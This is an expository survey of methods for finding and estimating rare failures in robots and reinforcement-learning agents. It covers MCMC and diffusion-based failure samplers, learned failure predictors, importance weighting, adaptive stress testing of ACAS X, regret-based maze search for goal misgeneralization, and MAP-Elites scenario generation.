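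In another test, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach targets on either side of a T-shaped divider on a table. The dynamical-system controller succeeded less than 15 percent of the time, although the same formula always succeeded when it moved only the hand, without the rest of the arm. Because failures were so common, successes were more informative, so Zhou and colleagues used RoCUS to sample targets where the hand ended closest to its goal. All of them were on the left. The formula steered the hand clear of the divider but did not account for the forearm and elbow, which tended to catch on the divider's edge when the arm reached to the right. The researchers doubled the safety margin around the edge from 10 to 20 centimeters. This greatly improved the success rate, and new sampling found successful targets on both sides.

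### Why not keep the most extreme of many random runs?

A simpler method is to run the robot in *N* random scenarios and keep the *k* rollouts that show the behavior most strongly, but *N* is hard to choose. Suppose the delivery robot passes a crowd at 0.2 meters in one delivery in 100, and a forklift at 0.1 meters in one delivery in 1,000. A tester who keeps the ten closest passes from 200 deliveries will probably get two crowds, no forklifts and eight unremarkable deliveries. Out of 20,000 deliveries, about 20 will pass a forklift at 0.1 meters, so all ten that the tester keeps will show forklifts and none will show crowds. RoCUS would show both, with crowds appearing more often because they are ten times as common and the robot's behavior there is almost as extreme.

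Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off when searching for the dynamical system's straightest paths. A small *N* did not reveal the open diagonal corridor that makes a straight path possible, while a large *N* revealed the corridor but missed the obstacles that often stand at its two ends. The RoCUS samples include these obstacles because of a flaw in the formula, which keeps bending the robot's path around an obstacle after the robot has passed it. An obstacle at each end can therefore keep the robot on the diagonal. Selecting the top *k* also treats a rollout just above the cutoff the same as the most extreme one and discards the other *N* − *k* runs.

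However, the advantage of RoCUS depends on how rare the behavior is. By the reasoning behind α, keeping the best tenth of 10,000 random runs gives 1,000 independent examples at roughly the same level as RoCUS with an α of 0.1. RoCUS gives 5,000 examples from the same number of runs after discarding half as burn-in, but neighboring examples resemble each other, so they contain less information than 5,000 independent ones would. Random runs are also easier to spread over many computers. RoCUS is much easier to justify at an α of 0.001, where a tester would need about 1,000 random runs for every example kept.

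### What the method requires

The tester has to write down a prior. This is easy in an arena where all obstacle positions can be treated as equally likely. For the delivery robot, it means stating how often each door is locked, how many people are in each room, and whether crowds and locked doors tend to occur together. If these numbers are wrong, the samples will be likely under the prior but not in the real building. Zhou and colleagues consider an explicit prior an advantage, because a robot often works in a different environment from the one where its developers built it. If the building's managers start locking the southwest door every day, the tester can change one probability and sample again.

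It is also hard to set σ when the behavior is very rare. At an α of 0.001, even 1,000 preliminary runs would yield only about one rollout in the range that determines σ.

Sampling also takes a long time when simulation is slow. Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples for each analysis and discarded the first 5,000 as burn-in. Each analysis generally took one to three hours on a consumer computer, but would take about a week if each rollout took a minute. Several chains of samples can run at once, but each needs its own burn-in.

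A chain may also explore too slowly, which is called slow mixing. If the robot gets lost behind a locked door and also behind a trolley, but does well in every scenario in between, a program that makes small changes may find one failure and never reach the other. The arm's targets lay in two separate regions, so Zhou and colleagues allowed proposals to jump between them. This requires the tester to know where the regions are. Their plots of behavior values show chains that settled quickly. Booth and colleagues caution that no test for when to stop is generally reliable, and that their sampler works only for images that a small set of numbers can describe.

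The biggest gap is in the evidence that these methods help reviewers. Zhou and colleagues write that RoCUS enables people to build better mental models of robots, but they ran no experiment with people. Their evidence is what they themselves learned about their controllers, and they left the design of a user interface to future work. Booth and colleagues say only that Bayes-TrEx has the potential to improve mental models. They also worry that people may trust a system too much when the search finds nothing bad.

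### Faster samplers of likely failures

Later work has focused on faster methods. Most of them search only for failures, and many vary the disturbances at each moment, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, instead of the layout of the environment.

Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, try to avoid the burn-in. Their sampler accepts only disturbances that cause a failure, with no relaxation of that condition, so it must start from a failure. If that failure is very unlikely, the sampler may never converge. They therefore first use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding it for choosing likely disturbances, for bringing the system closer to failure and for causing one. The sampler then starts from the likely failure the adversary finds. So far they have tried this on two simple problems.

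#### Following the slope

Random changes become inefficient when a scenario consists of hundreds of numbers, because most changes don't bring it closer to failure. If the simulator is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the outcome, the sampler can take large steps toward failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It relaxes the condition much as Bayes-TrEx does, using a narrow normal distribution over the distance to failure.

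Delecki and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pendulum while small random forces push it. Their method produced 9,800 failures in 10,000 sequences of pushes and took 22 minutes, while random sampling produced 30 and took 2 minutes. The samples also showed that the pendulum fell more easily to one side. Failures were harder to find for a simulated lunar lander. The method took more than six hours, and 16 percent of its samples were failures, compared with 0.003 percent for random sampling. In each experiment, they ran at least ten chains from different starting points to avoid getting stuck on one kind of failure.

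Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, combine the search for failures with repair. If J(x) is the cost of a rollout and J\* is the cost at which it counts as a failure, their posterior is approximately:

p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) · exp(−τ · max(0, J\* − J(x)))

The setting τ starts at 0, where the program samples ordinary scenarios, and rises toward 1, where failures count for more. Raising it gradually lowers the risk of settling on one kind of failure too early. Each repaired policy fails in other places, so the program alternates between repairing the policy and sampling new failures.

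Dawson and colleagues also tested the result on a physical one-tenth-scale car with a depth camera. The failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the car. In 20 random scenarios, the repaired policy was five times safer than the original, though 20 is a small sample for estimating a failure rate.

Their earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023), reported that sampling with slopes converged more than twice as fast as sampling without them. The benefit is less consistent for robots that use cameras, because the image changes abruptly when one object passes behind another, and the calculated slope can then be misleading. RADIUM handles this with the accept-or-reject step of Metropolis-Hastings, which can reject a bad jump. RADIUM also has a version that works without slopes, for the many simulators that are not differentiable.

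#### Training a generator of failures

Another approach is to train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a sample in small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate disturbances that cause failures. The method, DiFS, runs the system under random disturbances and measures how close each run comes to failing. It trains the model on the disturbances from the closest runs, uses it to generate new ones meant to come closer still, and repeats this until enough of them cause failures. DiFS doesn't need a differentiable simulator, and the trained model can produce new samples without a Markov chain or burn-in.

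A high failure rate is not enough to show that such a generator works. For a simulated lunar lander, random sampling needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to collect about 1,000 failures to use as a reference. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary much as Lipkis and Agogino do, caused a failure in 91 percent of its samples. But only 3 percent of the reference failures had a sample close by, because the adversary kept causing nearly the same failure. With DiFS, which used 100,000 simulations for training, 67 percent of samples failed and 88 percent of the reference failures had a sample close by.

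DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting et al., 2025) removes that restriction for a car crossing an intersection where one other car is present. The improvement over random sampling varied widely with the road the other car came from. When it came from the same road as the tested car, 21 percent of the diffusion model's samples ended in a collision, compared with 1,028 of 707 million random runs. When it came from the opposite road, only 0.5 percent did after 90 hours of training, about six times the rate of random sampling. For cars coming from the west, the samples covered only 43 percent of the true failures.

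Training a smaller model to imitate one of these models can make sampling much faster. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a smaller model that generates 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the full model. However, there are signs that the smaller model concentrates on the most likely failures and loses some variety.

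The scenarios these generators produce are harder for a reviewer to interpret than a floor plan with a locked door. Each of the lunar lander's failures consists of 400 sensor errors, two for each of 200 moments. Delecki and colleagues looked for the main patterns in these numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data varies most. The failures fell into two groups. In both, the errors were mostly a constant offset in the lander's observed position and tilt, which made it drift off the landing pad.

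## Finding rare failures with a learned failure predictor

Most of the faster samplers need a score for how close a run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues used only whether each run failed, and their simulated humanoid seldom failed. They therefore trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

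For each training episode, the researchers recorded whether the agent failed and the starting conditions *x*, such as the shape of a racetrack or the humanoid's initial pose. They also recorded θ, which describes the agent's version by how far its training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training program was adding to its actions. They trained a neural network on these records to estimate f(x, θ), the probability that version θ fails from start *x*. This required no extra runs because training had already produced the data. They left out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often.

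The search works as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 starting conditions at random from the scenario distribution (10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Use the network to estimate the finished agent's chance of failing from each.
3. Run the agent only from the start with the highest estimate.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw new candidates and repeat.

The network rates a candidate much faster than a simulator can run an episode. Drawing new candidates each time keeps the search from returning repeatedly to the single start with the highest estimate overall, which the network may be wrong about.

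In 2018, Uesato and colleagues reported these median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents for each task:

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,100 times |

(The last column is itself a median across agents, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two.) For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the whole procedure was still 61 times faster.

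A simpler method is to rerun the scenarios where the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. One of the five agents had learned to handle all its old failures, so replaying them found nothing, although the agent still fell from other starting poses.

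*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses the predictor to change scenarios as well as to choose among them. Its tool, Indago, calculates which part of a scenario most affects the predicted risk, then changes that part to raise the risk. In a parking task, it might turn the car to face away from its space. Indago repeats this many times before running the agent once. Across parking, humanoid and driving tasks, it found 50 percent more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method.

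### When weak and strong agents fail differently

All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar scenarios. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption with an idealized case in which the risk is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here *g(x)* is the difficulty of the scenario and *h(θ)* is how prone that version of the agent is to fail. The network can learn *g* from weak agents, which fail often. Its estimate of *h* for the finished agent may be far off, but this error multiplies every estimate by the same number, so the ranking of scenarios stays the same.

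The method does not work when the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. The delivery robot, for example, never entered the northeast room in training, so its training record contains no failures there, and a predictor would have no basis for rating a locked southwest door as dangerous.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran scenarios from training records with the finished agents to check how many old failures still occurred. In the parking task, 71 of the old failures, or roughly 60 percent, now passed, and 20 old passes now failed. Together these were only 2 percent of the 4,547 outcomes, because only about 2.6 percent of the scenarios had originally failed. About 60 percent of the old failures also now passed in the humanoid task, and nearly 40 percent did in a driving task. Some of the changes in the humanoid and driving tasks are due to chance,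 because their simulators do not always give the same result twice.

So a recorded failure is weak evidence about the finished agent, but a simple predictor trained on the parking record still had an average precision of 6.1 percent when tested on that agent, compared with 1.4 percent for a random ranking. (Average precision is the share of real failures among the scenarios rated riskiest, averaged over different cutoffs.) This advantage is useful for a search that only has to choose what to run next.

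### From a biased search to a failure rate

Because the search favors dangerous scenarios, its failures need the importance weights described earlier for the locked door. A short derivation shows why these weights give the true rate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario *x* in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) the agent's true chance of failing in it. The real failure rate is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

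Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from the test distribution, with each failure multiplied by a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). A tester can therefore estimate the real rate from *n* test runs:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise. The test must give every scenario in which the agent can fail some chance of being drawn.

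Suppose hard scenarios make up 1 percent of real use, and the agent fails in 10 percent of them and never in the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.1 percent. A tester who draws half of 1,000 tests from the hard scenarios can expect 50 failures, a raw failure rate of 5 percent. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 percent.

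The estimate is also much more precise than one from random testing. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would expect one failure and often see none or two. With half the tests on hard scenarios, the tester would expect 50 failures, typically give or take about 7, an error of 13 percent. Random testing would need about 55,000 runs to be that precise.

To estimate how often an agent fails, Uesato and colleagues draw scenarios from real use and test each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A scenario with four times the predicted risk is therefore twice as likely to be tested. They prove that this gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. If the predictions are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still right on average but varies more. The search that picks the worst of 1,000 candidates is unsuitable for estimating failure rates because it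 almost never runs a scenario with a low predicted risk.

That variation can be large. Suppose another 0.1 percent of real scenarios have a trolley in the way and always end in failure, which doubles the true rate to 0.2 percent. The predictor rates them as safe, so a trolley appears in only one test in 100,000, and each trolley failure has a weight of 100. In 99 out of 100 test series, the tester sees no trolley and reports about 0.1 percent. In the other series, a single trolley raises the estimate to about 10 percent. The average over many series is correct, but hardly any single series comes close to the true rate.

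Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random result if it includes at least several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs.

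### The most likely path to a failure

Failure predictors rate scenarios that are fixed before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second learner, the adversary mentioned earlier, to choose disturbances at each step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its goal as finding the most likely path to a failure, which Corso and colleagues treat as a separate task from finding any failure or estimating the failure rate. If xₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and sₜ the state of the simulation, the learner tries to maximize

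p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

over all paths that end in failure. Likelihood matters because an adversary can nearly always cause a failure somehow. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it.

The learner's reward has three parts:

- **At each step:** log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- **At the end, after a failure:** a fixed bonus.
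- **At the end, without a failure:** a penalty equal to how far the run was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the reward favors any failure over none, and likelier failures over less likely ones. Suppose a drone crashes if gusts over three seconds add up to three standard deviations. If the gusts are normally distributed, one gust of three standard deviations lowers the reward by 3²/2 = 4.5, while three gusts of one standard deviation lower it by only 1.5 in total. The learner is therefore trained towards the second path, which is e³, or about 20, times as likely.

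Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The learner controlled how the simulated pilots flew, except for the climbs and descents that ACAS X had ordered. It searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The search results are not accident rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble.

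In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first instruction, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another encounter, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

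Other near-collisions happened because a pilot suddenly accelerated toward an aircraft passing above or below. ACAS X could prevent these by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues concluded that the designers had to weigh how likely each situation was. Lee's team thought sudden maneuvers were even rarer than their simulation implied, because the simulation left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful.

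They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. Out of 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS did.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car at a crosswalk. The learner controlled the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors, and it exploited the car's rule of ignoring anyone not yet on the road.

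Many paths may end in failure, so the probability of the most likely failure path is not the failure rate. The learner may also keep causing nearly the same failure, as the lunar lander experiment showed. The method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also chooses disturbances according to the current state, but adds importance weighting to estimate the failure rate.

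### Validation methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to find more varied failures with learned predictors and to use more of the training record. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second objective to Indago so that it searches for scenarios that are both risky and different from one another.

Xu and colleagues train a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will do and what will happen next. For each candidate scenario, their program predicts several episodes and averages the chance of failure over them to get a score. With 50 simulator runs, their best searches found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best searches with older predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. They counted only failures that were not already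 in the training record. In one of their driving searches, 33 of the 36.8 failures in an average series were exact repeats. The score ranks scenarios but is not a probability, so it would be misleading to show it to a reviewer as a failure rate.

Researchers still use importance weighting to estimate failure rates. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to decide where to sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate after a given number of tests.

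Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance weighting to language models. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a rare output. To produce that output more often, they alter the model's weights, sample from the altered model, and multiply each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This ratio is a product over all the words or word fragments in the output, so small differences accumulate. If the two models differ by 10 percent at each of 100 fragments, always in the same direction, the ratio differs from 1 by a factor of nearly 14,000. They therefore limit how much the altered model may differ from the original.

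For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the easiest of the tested events to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation used to alter the model. The estimates are still rough. On the smaller of the two models tested, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models were small by current standards, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

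### What a rate adds to a clip

A clip of the delivery robot circling in the northeast room doesn't show whether this happens once in 1,000 deliveries or once in a million. If the robot makes 200 deliveries a day, it loses a parcel every five days at the first rate and about every 14 years at the second. A reviewer might accept the robot only at the second rate. Yang and colleagues argue that people need estimates of failure rates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, what to fix first and where to assign human oversight.

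Failure rates also help a reviewer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random tests, 36 of them never fell, so a reviewer could not have used those tests to choose among them. Weighted testing led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have worked.

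A tester can also add up the weights separately for each kind of failure and put a rate next to each clip. The reviewer then knows that the locked door accounts for most lost parcels, even if the search found more failures involving trolleys. The label should include the uncertainty, because if an estimate of one in 1,000 is accurate to within a factor of three, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 3,000 to one in 333.

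If conditions change, the tester can often update the estimated failure rate without running the agent again. Suppose the hard scenarios in the earlier example rise from 1 percent of real use to 5 percent. Each of the 50 failures now has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the same 1,000 tests give a failure rate of 0.5 percent.

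## Searching generated levels for many different failures

An agent can fail because of something that happens during a run, such as a gust hitting a drone, or because of the layout alone, as in a maze. Testers can create as many layouts as they want with procedural generation, which builds environments automatically from parameters and random numbers. Researchers who work with games and mazes call each resulting scenario a level.

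*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) generated 1,100 random 3D mazes with a method based on depth-first search. Such a method starts from a grid of closed cells. It moves from one cell to a random unvisited neighbor, removes the wall between them, and steps back whenever it has no unvisited neighbor left, until every cell is connected. In each maze, the agent had 1,200 steps to reach a goal as many times as it could.

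Running an agent in random mazes is still random testing. A simple search for difficult mazes works like this:

1. Generate some random mazes and run the agent several times in each.
2. Keep the mazes where it reaches the goal least often.
3. Copy these mazes, moving a wall or two in each copy.
4. Run the agent in the copies and return to step 2.

A 10 by 10 grid in which each square is wall or floor has about 10³⁰ possible layouts, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of them. The search still works if moving one wall usually changes the agent's performance only a little.

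In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimized the structure of mazes in a first-person navigation task where agents had reached human-level performance on average. They found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal, and some of these were surprisingly simple. Reviewers therefore can't assume that an agent that is good at complicated mazes can also manage easy ones.

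The failures also transferred to other agents, even ones with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the failures come from something the agents share, such as the kind of mazes they trained in. A maze where one agent fails is therefore worth testing on others.

### Scoring a level by regret

The easiest way to make an agent score badly is to wall off the goal. Testers can forbid or repair such levels, or they can use an objective that gives them a score of zero. Regret is the gap between the best score that any policy could achieve in a level and the agent's own:

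regret(x) = max_π′ V(π′, x) − V(π, x)

V(π, x) is the average total reward of the agent's policy π in level *x*, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Suppose the delivery robot again earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per second, with a limit of 120 seconds:

| Level | Robot's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 60 | 60 | 0 |
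| Southwest door locked | −120 | 50 | 170 |
| Both routes locked | −120 | −120 | 0 |

The robot earns the same reward on the last two levels, so a search for low reward cannot distinguish them, but a search for high regret picks the one where the robot could have delivered the parcel.

The best possible score can be hard to find. In a small maze, a program can compute the shortest path. For other levels, researchers often use the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. If the delivery robot has never got through the northeast room, its highest score with the southwest door locked is −120, so the estimated regret is 0 and the search skips the level. A second agent or a route planner could give a better estimate if it succeeds where the robot fails.

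Regret can also be high when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose one of the two doors is locked at random, and the robot can't tell which until it gets there. The best policy for each level goes straight to the open door, so the robot has regret whenever it guesses wrong, even if no robot could guess better. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes an experiment in which a training program could choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. When it ranked them by exact regret, it chose T-mazes almost exclusively, and the agent performed poorly in ordinary mazes. Choosing clips by regret could similarly leave a reviewer with clips that show only bad luck.

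### Agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent may perform well in training because it has learned a goal that usually coincides with the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most of the training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that had learned to go to that corner did as well as one that had learned to find cheese. If the cheese were elsewhere, the mouse that had learned to go to the corner would still run there skillfully, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

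Only levels that separate the two goals can reveal the problem, and these may be rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one in 1,000 training levels separates the goals. A mouse that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average, which is too little for training to correct reliably. But its regret can be large in a level that separates the goals, so a search for high regret will favor that level.

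Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the minimum, the agent will also score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels the search could choose from. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

They then compared three training methods in three maze tasks. Ordinary training used random levels. One regret-based method kept and reused the random levels with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also made small edits to the levels it kept.

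With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the three tasks unless about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third task, about 1 percent was enough. When ACCEL had the exact best possible score for every level, agents learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

ACCEL did worse when it used estimated regret, and in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The levels that separated the goals contained few chests, so the mouse seldom scored high in them by chance. The estimate of the best possible score was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too low, as with the locked southwest door.

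These experiments use the search during training, but a tester could also run it on a finished agent. It should find mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. However, the search must be able to change the feature that matters. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into one that separated the goals, so the method failed when the training set had no such levels. In another version, the edits could do this, and the mouse could learn the right goal even when there were no such levels at the start.

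A search for high regret depends on the reward function, as a search for low reward does. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, the mouse's regret would be zero when it went there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested what the trained mice had learned by placing the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. They colored each square by the mouse's average reward when the cheese was there. The resulting picture shows which positions the mouse can handle, which a reviewer couldn't learn from a single failure.

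### Keeping an archive of failures

A tester can try every value of one feature with 122 positions, but not every combination of ten continuous features. Quality diversity methods instead search for a collection of scenarios that score high on the objective and differ in ways the tester chose.

In MAP-Elites, a widely used method of this kind, the tester chooses two or more behavior functions as the axes of a grid. Some of them, such as the distance between two objects, may depend only on the scenario and not on what the agent does. The grid's cells form an archive, and each cell can hold one scenario. The search works as follows:

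1. Run some random scenarios and assign each to the cell that matches its values on the axes.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its scenario with a small random change.
3. Run the agent in the new scenario and compute its objective *f* and its values on the axes.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if its *f* is higher than that of the scenario already there. Otherwise discard it.
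5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The aim is to make this sum over all *M* cells as large as possible:

J = Σᵢ f(xᵢ), for i = 1 to M

Here xᵢ is the scenario in cell *i*, and an empty cell counts as 0. The sum therefore rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure for a filled one.

*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) explains the idea with a robot arm that helps to steam vegetables. The user is supposed to empty the boiling water into the sink before the robot puts the pot back on the stove. This works well in a user study, but in one home the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks it up, stretches toward the stove, reaches the limit of its motors' strength and drops the boiling water.

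In this example, Nikolaidis's two axes are how rationally the user acts and how far the pot is from the stove. The objective is the negative of the team's performance, so failures score high. The accident belongs in a cell with low rationality and a long distance.

For example, suppose the tester divides each axis into ten intervals and rescales the objective to run from 0 to 100. The accident scores 95 and falls in cell (2, 9). If the robot strains but doesn't drop the pot in another scenario from that cell, and that scenario scores 60, the program discards it. A scenario with an attentive user and an equally distant stove belongs in cell (9, 9). It may score only 10, but the program keeps it if the cell is empty.

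The program may later copy the accident scenario and move the stove slightly closer, which puts the new scenario in cell (2, 8). If the robot drops the pot in this scenario too, the archive begins to show how close the stove has to be for the robot to cope with a forgetful user. Nikolaidis calls the stored scenarios stepping stones because the search uses them to reach new cells.

### Two bottles and a joystick

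*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that a person steers toward a bottle with a joystick. The robot uses the joystick movements to predict which bottle the person wants, and helps by moving toward the predicted bottle. Its control program, hindsight optimization, was widely used and had worked well in many settings.

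Each scenario specified the positions of two or three bottles in an area of 25 by 20 centimeters, and five numbers that moved points on the simulated person's path up to 5 centimeters to either side of a straight line. The objective was the time the robot took to reach the intended bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. The first axis was the distance from the intended bottle to the nearest other bottle. The second was either the path's total deviation from the straight line or an estimate of how rationally the person steered.

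Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random scenarios and with CMA-ES, an optimizer that looks for a single best solution by concentrating its samples where scores are high. Each method ran 10,000 scenarios. The table shows the average share of cells each method filled over five trials.

| Second axis and number of bottles | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
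| Deviation, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Deviation, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

The summed objective for the middle row was 7,782 seconds for random scenarios, 7,422 for CMA-ES and 11,216 for MAP-Elites. In the 2,500-cell archive, these sums average about 6.4, 7.6 and 7.1 seconds per filled cell, respectively. CMA-ES therefore had the longest average delay per filled cell but filled the fewest cells.

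Random scenarios leave many cells empty because sampling a scenario's parameters uniformly doesn't spread the results evenly along the axes. A user is nearly perfect only if all five deviations are small. The chance that all five are below 1 centimeter is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, so 10,000 random scenarios contain only about three such users. MAP-Elites can start from one of these scenarios and make small changes to it.

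Some of the failures the search found were predictable. If the bottles were close together and the person steered badly, the robot went to the wrong bottle. But the robot also failed with nearly perfect users, which surprised Fontaine and Nikolaidis. When they replayed one of these runs, they saw two bottles, one behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, the robot reached the near one and stopped there.

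Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the problem to two causes. The program assigns a lower cost to a bottle once the gripper is near it, so the robot overestimated the probability that the person wanted that bottle. The simulated person also pushed the joystick more gently near each point on the path, so the robot's own movement toward the near bottle canceled the push. Without the drop in cost, the robot reached the right bottle. A person could also free the robot by pushing the joystick as hard as possible, so real users would eventually succeed, but they would have to push against the robot's movement. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced several of the generated scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick.

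Neither axis measured whether the bottles were in line, so the archive showed only that there were failures in a region where there should have been none. The researchers discovered the reason by watching the run. They suggest adding the bottles' alignment as an axis and searching again.

Another test placed an obstacle on the table and used a simpler control program that blends the person's command with the robot's own. The arm sometimes hit the obstacle even with a nearly perfect user. The person and the robot had each chosen a safe path, but on opposite sides of the obstacle, and the average of the two went through it.

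### Faster ways to fill the archive

MAP-Elites changes scenarios in random directions, which is wasteful if one part of the archive is already full of severe failures. CMA-ME, a later method, ranks each batch of new scenarios by how much they improve the archive and shifts its sampling toward the best of them. Improvement is the new scenario's objective value minus that of the scenario it would replace.

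This can make the search leave a promising region too early. Nikolaidis gives the example of a cell whose current scenario scores 0.3. A new scenario that scores 99 improves on it by 98.7, but if the next one scores 100, it improves on that by only 1. The search will then probably move elsewhere, even though it has just found a worse failure.

CMA-MAE compares each new scenario with a threshold *t*, which it keeps for every cell and raises gradually:

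t ← (1 − α)t + αf

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the threshold rises. If α is 0.5 and five scenarios in a row score 100 in a cell that started empty, they count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Under CMA-ME, the first would count as 100 and the others as 0.

The gradual threshold also helps with failures that all get the same score, such as runs that reach the time limit. Once CMA-ME has filled the nearby cells with such runs, nothing counts as an improvement and the search has no direction to follow. CMA-MAE's thresholds are lower in cells it has visited less often, which draws the search toward those cells.

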